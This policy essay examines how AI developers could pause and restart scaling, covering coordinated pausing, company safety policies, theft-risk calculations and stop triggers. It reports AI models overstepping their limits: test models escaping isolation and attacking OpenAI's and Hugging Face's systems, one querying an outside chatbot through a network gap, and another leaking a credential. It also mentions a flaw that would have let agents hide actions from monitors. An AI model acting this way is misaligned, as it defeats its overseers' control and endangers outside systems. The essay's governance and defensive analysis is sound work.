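In 2023, companies began to write rules for when they would stop scaling. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy that year, and the first one began as a pilot in September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and required safeguards for each level, including security for the weights. If Anthropic's models became more capable than its safeguards allowed for, the company had to pause training until the safeguards caught up.

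This rule bound only one company. In the same month, Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for all the leading developers. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test leading models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
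3. The other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer finds out why the model failed and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the developers reach agreed safety thresholds.

The trigger is a model's capabilities, not its developer's security. Security becomes a requirement at the fourth step, when the developer has to isolate the model and do more to prevent theft. Alaga and Schuett thought this might one day require military-grade security against states. A developer that needs years to build such security would have to start before any model fails a test.

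The scheme could make theft more attractive, because announcing that a model is dangerous shows thieves which one to steal. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a shared auditor could notify the other developers, mainly to ease antitrust concerns. A confidential notice would also attract less attention than a public announcement.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their pausing scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for all developers, and a legal duty. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause when they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett do not set a danger threshold or define which models count as similar, so two developers could both accept the scheme and still disagree about whether it applied to them.

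Governments then adopted a looser form of the rule. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards were not in place. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recounts that 16 AI companies signed commitments on frontier safety at the Seoul summit in 2024. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. However, each company set its own thresholds, and no outside body could order it to stop. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of company policies.

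In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop scaling unilaterally. It argues in the revised policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also doubted that any company could put the strongest protections in place alone. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

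Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The timing also weakens the case for relying on such promises, because Anthropic withdrew the commitment when it began to look burdensome, which is the situation it was meant for. In the company's defence, critics had long told its staff that the old security goal was unachievable, and an open revision is better than a promise that everyone expects it to break.

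Anthropic's main argument is about a company that pauses alone. It is much weaker against a rule that binds all the leading developers, since none of them would fall behind the others. It still has some force if a capable developer stays outside the consortium or someone steals a member's weights.

### How Plan A raises its ceiling

In Plan A, the ceiling that the United States and China raise together delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, the authors expect the treaty to collapse eventually, so they want to slow AI down only in ways that let alignment research, the study of how to make AI behave as intended, get ahead of other AI research.

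On this reading, safety research determines when the ceiling on scaling can be raised. Each increase also gives a covert project a better model to steal, so the weights have to be secure at every step.

Readers argued about whether limits on data centres are enough. One wanted penalties for spreading new research methods, because an efficient enough method might run on modest hardware. A scenario author replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable if only the two governments knew of such a method, since each could secretly use it.

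Better methods also weaken a limit that members set on training computation. At the historical rate given earlier, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years just to hold capabilities steady. Plan A tries to slow the improvement of methods. One commenter would rather let methods improve and restrict the supply of chips, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

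The scenario also includes Plan S, a much longer halt, which it presents as a serious alternative that might even be better than Plan A.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped and restarted training twice in 2026. Both pauses began after models broke out of the systems in which OpenAI was training or testing them, not after a theft of weights.

| | July and August | September and October |
|---|---|---|
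| Trigger | Models under test attacked Hugging Face, and a coming model showed signs of critical hacking ability | A research model reached an outside chatbot |
| What stopped | Risky uses of leading models in research clusters, and two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models |
| Condition for restarting | Each type of work had to meet new security requirements | OpenAI had to confirm the repair and complete more red-team tests |
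| Who judged | OpenAI | OpenAI |

In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of AI agents found a way out and hundreds of them took part in the attack.

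OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might have internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs.

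The other reason for the slowdown was Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. At that level the framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. Many uses of Astra stayed on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems, and safety research had priority. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

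Under the new rules, automated monitors were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work again. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The monitors rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect a model's actual goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out.

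Another model escaped containment on 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced these measures. It was working on an information-search task without internet access and found a gap in the network restrictions that let it query a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

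OpenAI set two conditions for ending the second pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and run more red-team tests. It set no numerical threshold for either condition, such as how many attacks had to fail. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with better alignment training instead.

For the tests, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to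 keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

So the company that wanted to restart also set the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This arrangement might be enough for a company's own rules, but it would not satisfy a rival in a consortium, who would want to choose the testers and see the results before training resumed.

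OpenAI has since tried to make its rules more formal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for the research, internal use and release stages. Training now takes place offline, and a central mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

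These measures address escaping models, but some also help against thieves. Offline training, for example, removes a route by which weights could leave. A model that breaks out can also make theft easier without touching its own weights. In one incident that TechSpot describes, an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub token, a credential for a code-sharing site, in a public repository. A thief who finds such a credential might use it to get into the company's systems.

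### A shared limit on capabilities

At a staff meeting during these months, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. According to TechSpot, this helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, so the legal obstacle that Alaga and Schuett foresaw in 2023 has now arisen.

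On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. At each limit, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how a developer would pass the check.

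OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because it takes little compute to calculate and is a single number.

But a limit on perplexity alone would not be enough. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write software or find security flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could respect the limit while its model became much more dangerous.

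The gap matters for theft as well, because a thief wants a model for what it can do, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in value. A consortium would do better to base its limits on several tests of useful and dangerous abilities, and to keep some of the tests secret so that developers cannot train for them. It would also need a separate limit on the theft hazard, since a model that people can monitor well may still be easy to steal.

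### A resumption test

Suppose a consortium wants to train a model that would be uniquely dangerous for 18 months, until openly available models match it. The members accept a 5 percent chance of theft over that period. If the hazard h is constant, it has to satisfy

1 − (1 − h)^1.5 ≤ 0.05,

so h must be no more than 1 − 0.95^(1/1.5), or about 3.4 percent a year.

Seven experts study the same security case and estimate the annual hazard at 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 15 percent. Whether the consortium may resume depends on which figure its rule uses:

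| Figure that decides | Hazard per year | Chance of theft in 18 months | Result | Longest period within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3% | 4.5% | Resume | 20 months |
| Mean | 5% | 7.4% | Wait | 12 months |
| Highest estimate | 15% | 22% | Wait | Just under 4 months |

The median again ignores how extreme the highest estimate is. A rule that follows the highest estimate gives one person a veto, and the more experts a consortium asks, the more likely one of them is to name a very high figure. If the members have no reason to trust one expert more than another, the mean is the best guide to the actual chance of theft, because it accounts for the possibility that the most worried expert is right.

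In this example, the mean is above the limit mostly because of one estimate. The members should therefore ask why that estimate is so high before they spend money on general improvements. Suppose the expert attributes 12 of the 15 percentage points to a possible backdoor in the chips. If an inspection convinces the expert that there is none, that estimate falls to 3 percent and the mean to 3.3, just under the limit. Without the inspection, new defences would have to cut all seven estimates by about a third to lower the mean as much.

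The 18-month lead is also an estimate. If openly available models catch up after 12 months, the consortium could resume under the mean as well. If they need two years, it could not resume even under the median, which would give a 5.9 percent chance of theft. A member that wants to resume has a reason to argue that competitors are close behind, so the consortium should agree on how to estimate the lead before it asks anyone to estimate the hazard.

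A narrow pass deserves some suspicion because the difference between 3.3 and 3.4 percent is far smaller than the experts' uncertainty. Also, a consortium that keeps commissioning studies will eventually get one that comes in under the limit. It can guard against this by fixing the number of assessments in advance and keeping every estimate on the record.

### Stages of a restart

Restarting in stages lets the consortium learn from small steps before it takes large ones. Security work and safety research can resume first, as at OpenAI in August, followed by small training runs that test the new protections. The full run comes next, with the weights confined to the training site. Internal use and public release should each need separate approval, because each spreads the weights to more machines and people.

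The members can treat the 5 percent as a budget for all the stages. Suppose training takes six months at a hazard of 2 percent a year, and 12 months of internal use follow at 4 percent. The chance of theft is then 1 − 0.98^0.5 × 0.96, or just under 5 percent, which uses up the budget. If the developer instead releases the model publicly for the last six of those 12 months, at a hazard of 10 percent a year, the total rises to 8 percent. The developer would have to delay the release or find a safer way to serve the model.

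The rules have to cover models that nobody intends to release. Company frameworks often treat these models separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties in California and the EU, applies its risk processes to models the company has released. It applies them to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. That wording doesn't clearly cover the theft of an internal research model.

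Approvals should also expire. OpenAI's experience in September shows how quickly evidence can go out of date, since the August tests missed the gap that the next model used. A consortium could let each approval lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer moves the weights, changes the chips or trains a more capable model. The developer would then have to show that its protection is still adequate, without the other members having to prove that it has become worse.

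### Triggers for stopping again

If members have to debate whether an event is serious enough for a new pause, they will usually find reasons to continue. They can avoid this by agreeing on a list before the restart:

| Event | What stops | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| More data leaves the site than the limit allows | Training and all outside connections | Investigators explain where the data went |
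| A red team reaches the weights | Use of the weights at every site with the same weakness | The repair survives a new series of attacks |
| Researchers publish an attack on the site's chips | New copies on those chips | A fix, or physical protection that blocks the attack |
| A model breaks out of its test system | All runs in similar systems | Outside testers fail to repeat the escape |
| The model turns out more capable than planned | Further training and release | A new security case for the stronger attackers it may attract |

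The stop has to work within minutes. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the 3.3-terabyte DeepSeek file would take about 44 minutes to copy. A thief could have copied it three times in the two and a half hours that OpenAI's model ran on after the automatic shutdown failed. In 35 seconds, the thief would get about 44 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent of the file. But OpenAI's mechanism halts a model's output, and someone copying files directly doesn't need the model to run, so a site also needs a switch that cuts its outgoing connections. Staff have to test that switch regularly.

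Stopping should be easier than restarting. For example, any inspector could order a halt of a few days, but if a real problem is found, only the full decision procedure could end the halt. Some halts will turn out to be unnecessary. If one false alarm a month stops training for a day, the developer loses about 3 percent of its training time, which is probably a small loss compared with losing the weights. Frequent false alarms also lead staff to ignore real ones, so the members should review any trigger that repeatedly goes off for no reason.

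### After a suspected theft

A developer will seldom be certain that someone has stolen its weights. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance of a theft during the past year, and the logs contain a pattern that occurs in 80 percent of thefts but also in 2 percent of years without one. The chance of a theft is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.019), or about 68 percent. Investigators may need months to confirm the theft or rule it out, and by then the thief could be using the model. The consortium should therefore agree on a level of suspicion at which members act as if the theft were certain.

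In the first hours, the developer can cut the outgoing connections, cancel credentials, replace the keys to other copies and save the logs on a separate system. This may prevent the theft if the thief has only part of the file. With the egress limit of 15 megabytes a day from the earlier security case, 60 days of undetected copying would yield 900 megabytes. Even if the thief compressed the 1,000-gigabyte file a hundredfold, that would be less than a tenth of the 10 gigabytes needed. The developer should also protect the model's architecture and serving software, because the weights are harder to use without them.

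Other members need to hear about a theft quickly, because the same weakness may expose their copies. To make holders less likely to hide a theft, the consortium could expel only those that conceal one. A holder that reports a theft within, say, 72 hours could keep its vote and its access to the shared models while others look after the weights.

If the thief has the whole file, nobody can get it back, but others can still limit the damage. In the earlier example, a thief needed three months to get the weights running. During that time, the developer can use its own copy to look for the software flaws that the stolen copy could find, and help the owners of important systems fix them. Cloud companies can check suspicious customers for signs of the model, and governments can restrict sales of chips to the suspected thief. These measures work best against criminals and companies that have to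 rent computers, and do little against a state with its own data centres.

The members also have to decide whether to go on scaling. Some will want to train a better model at once to restore their lead. But until investigators find out how the thief got in, the thief could steal the new weights the same way. A long pause is also risky, because the thief may use the stolen model to build a better one. The consortium could limit training to a site that shares no staff, suppliers or network with the breached one. Building such a site after a theft would take too long, so the consortium would have to keep one ready.
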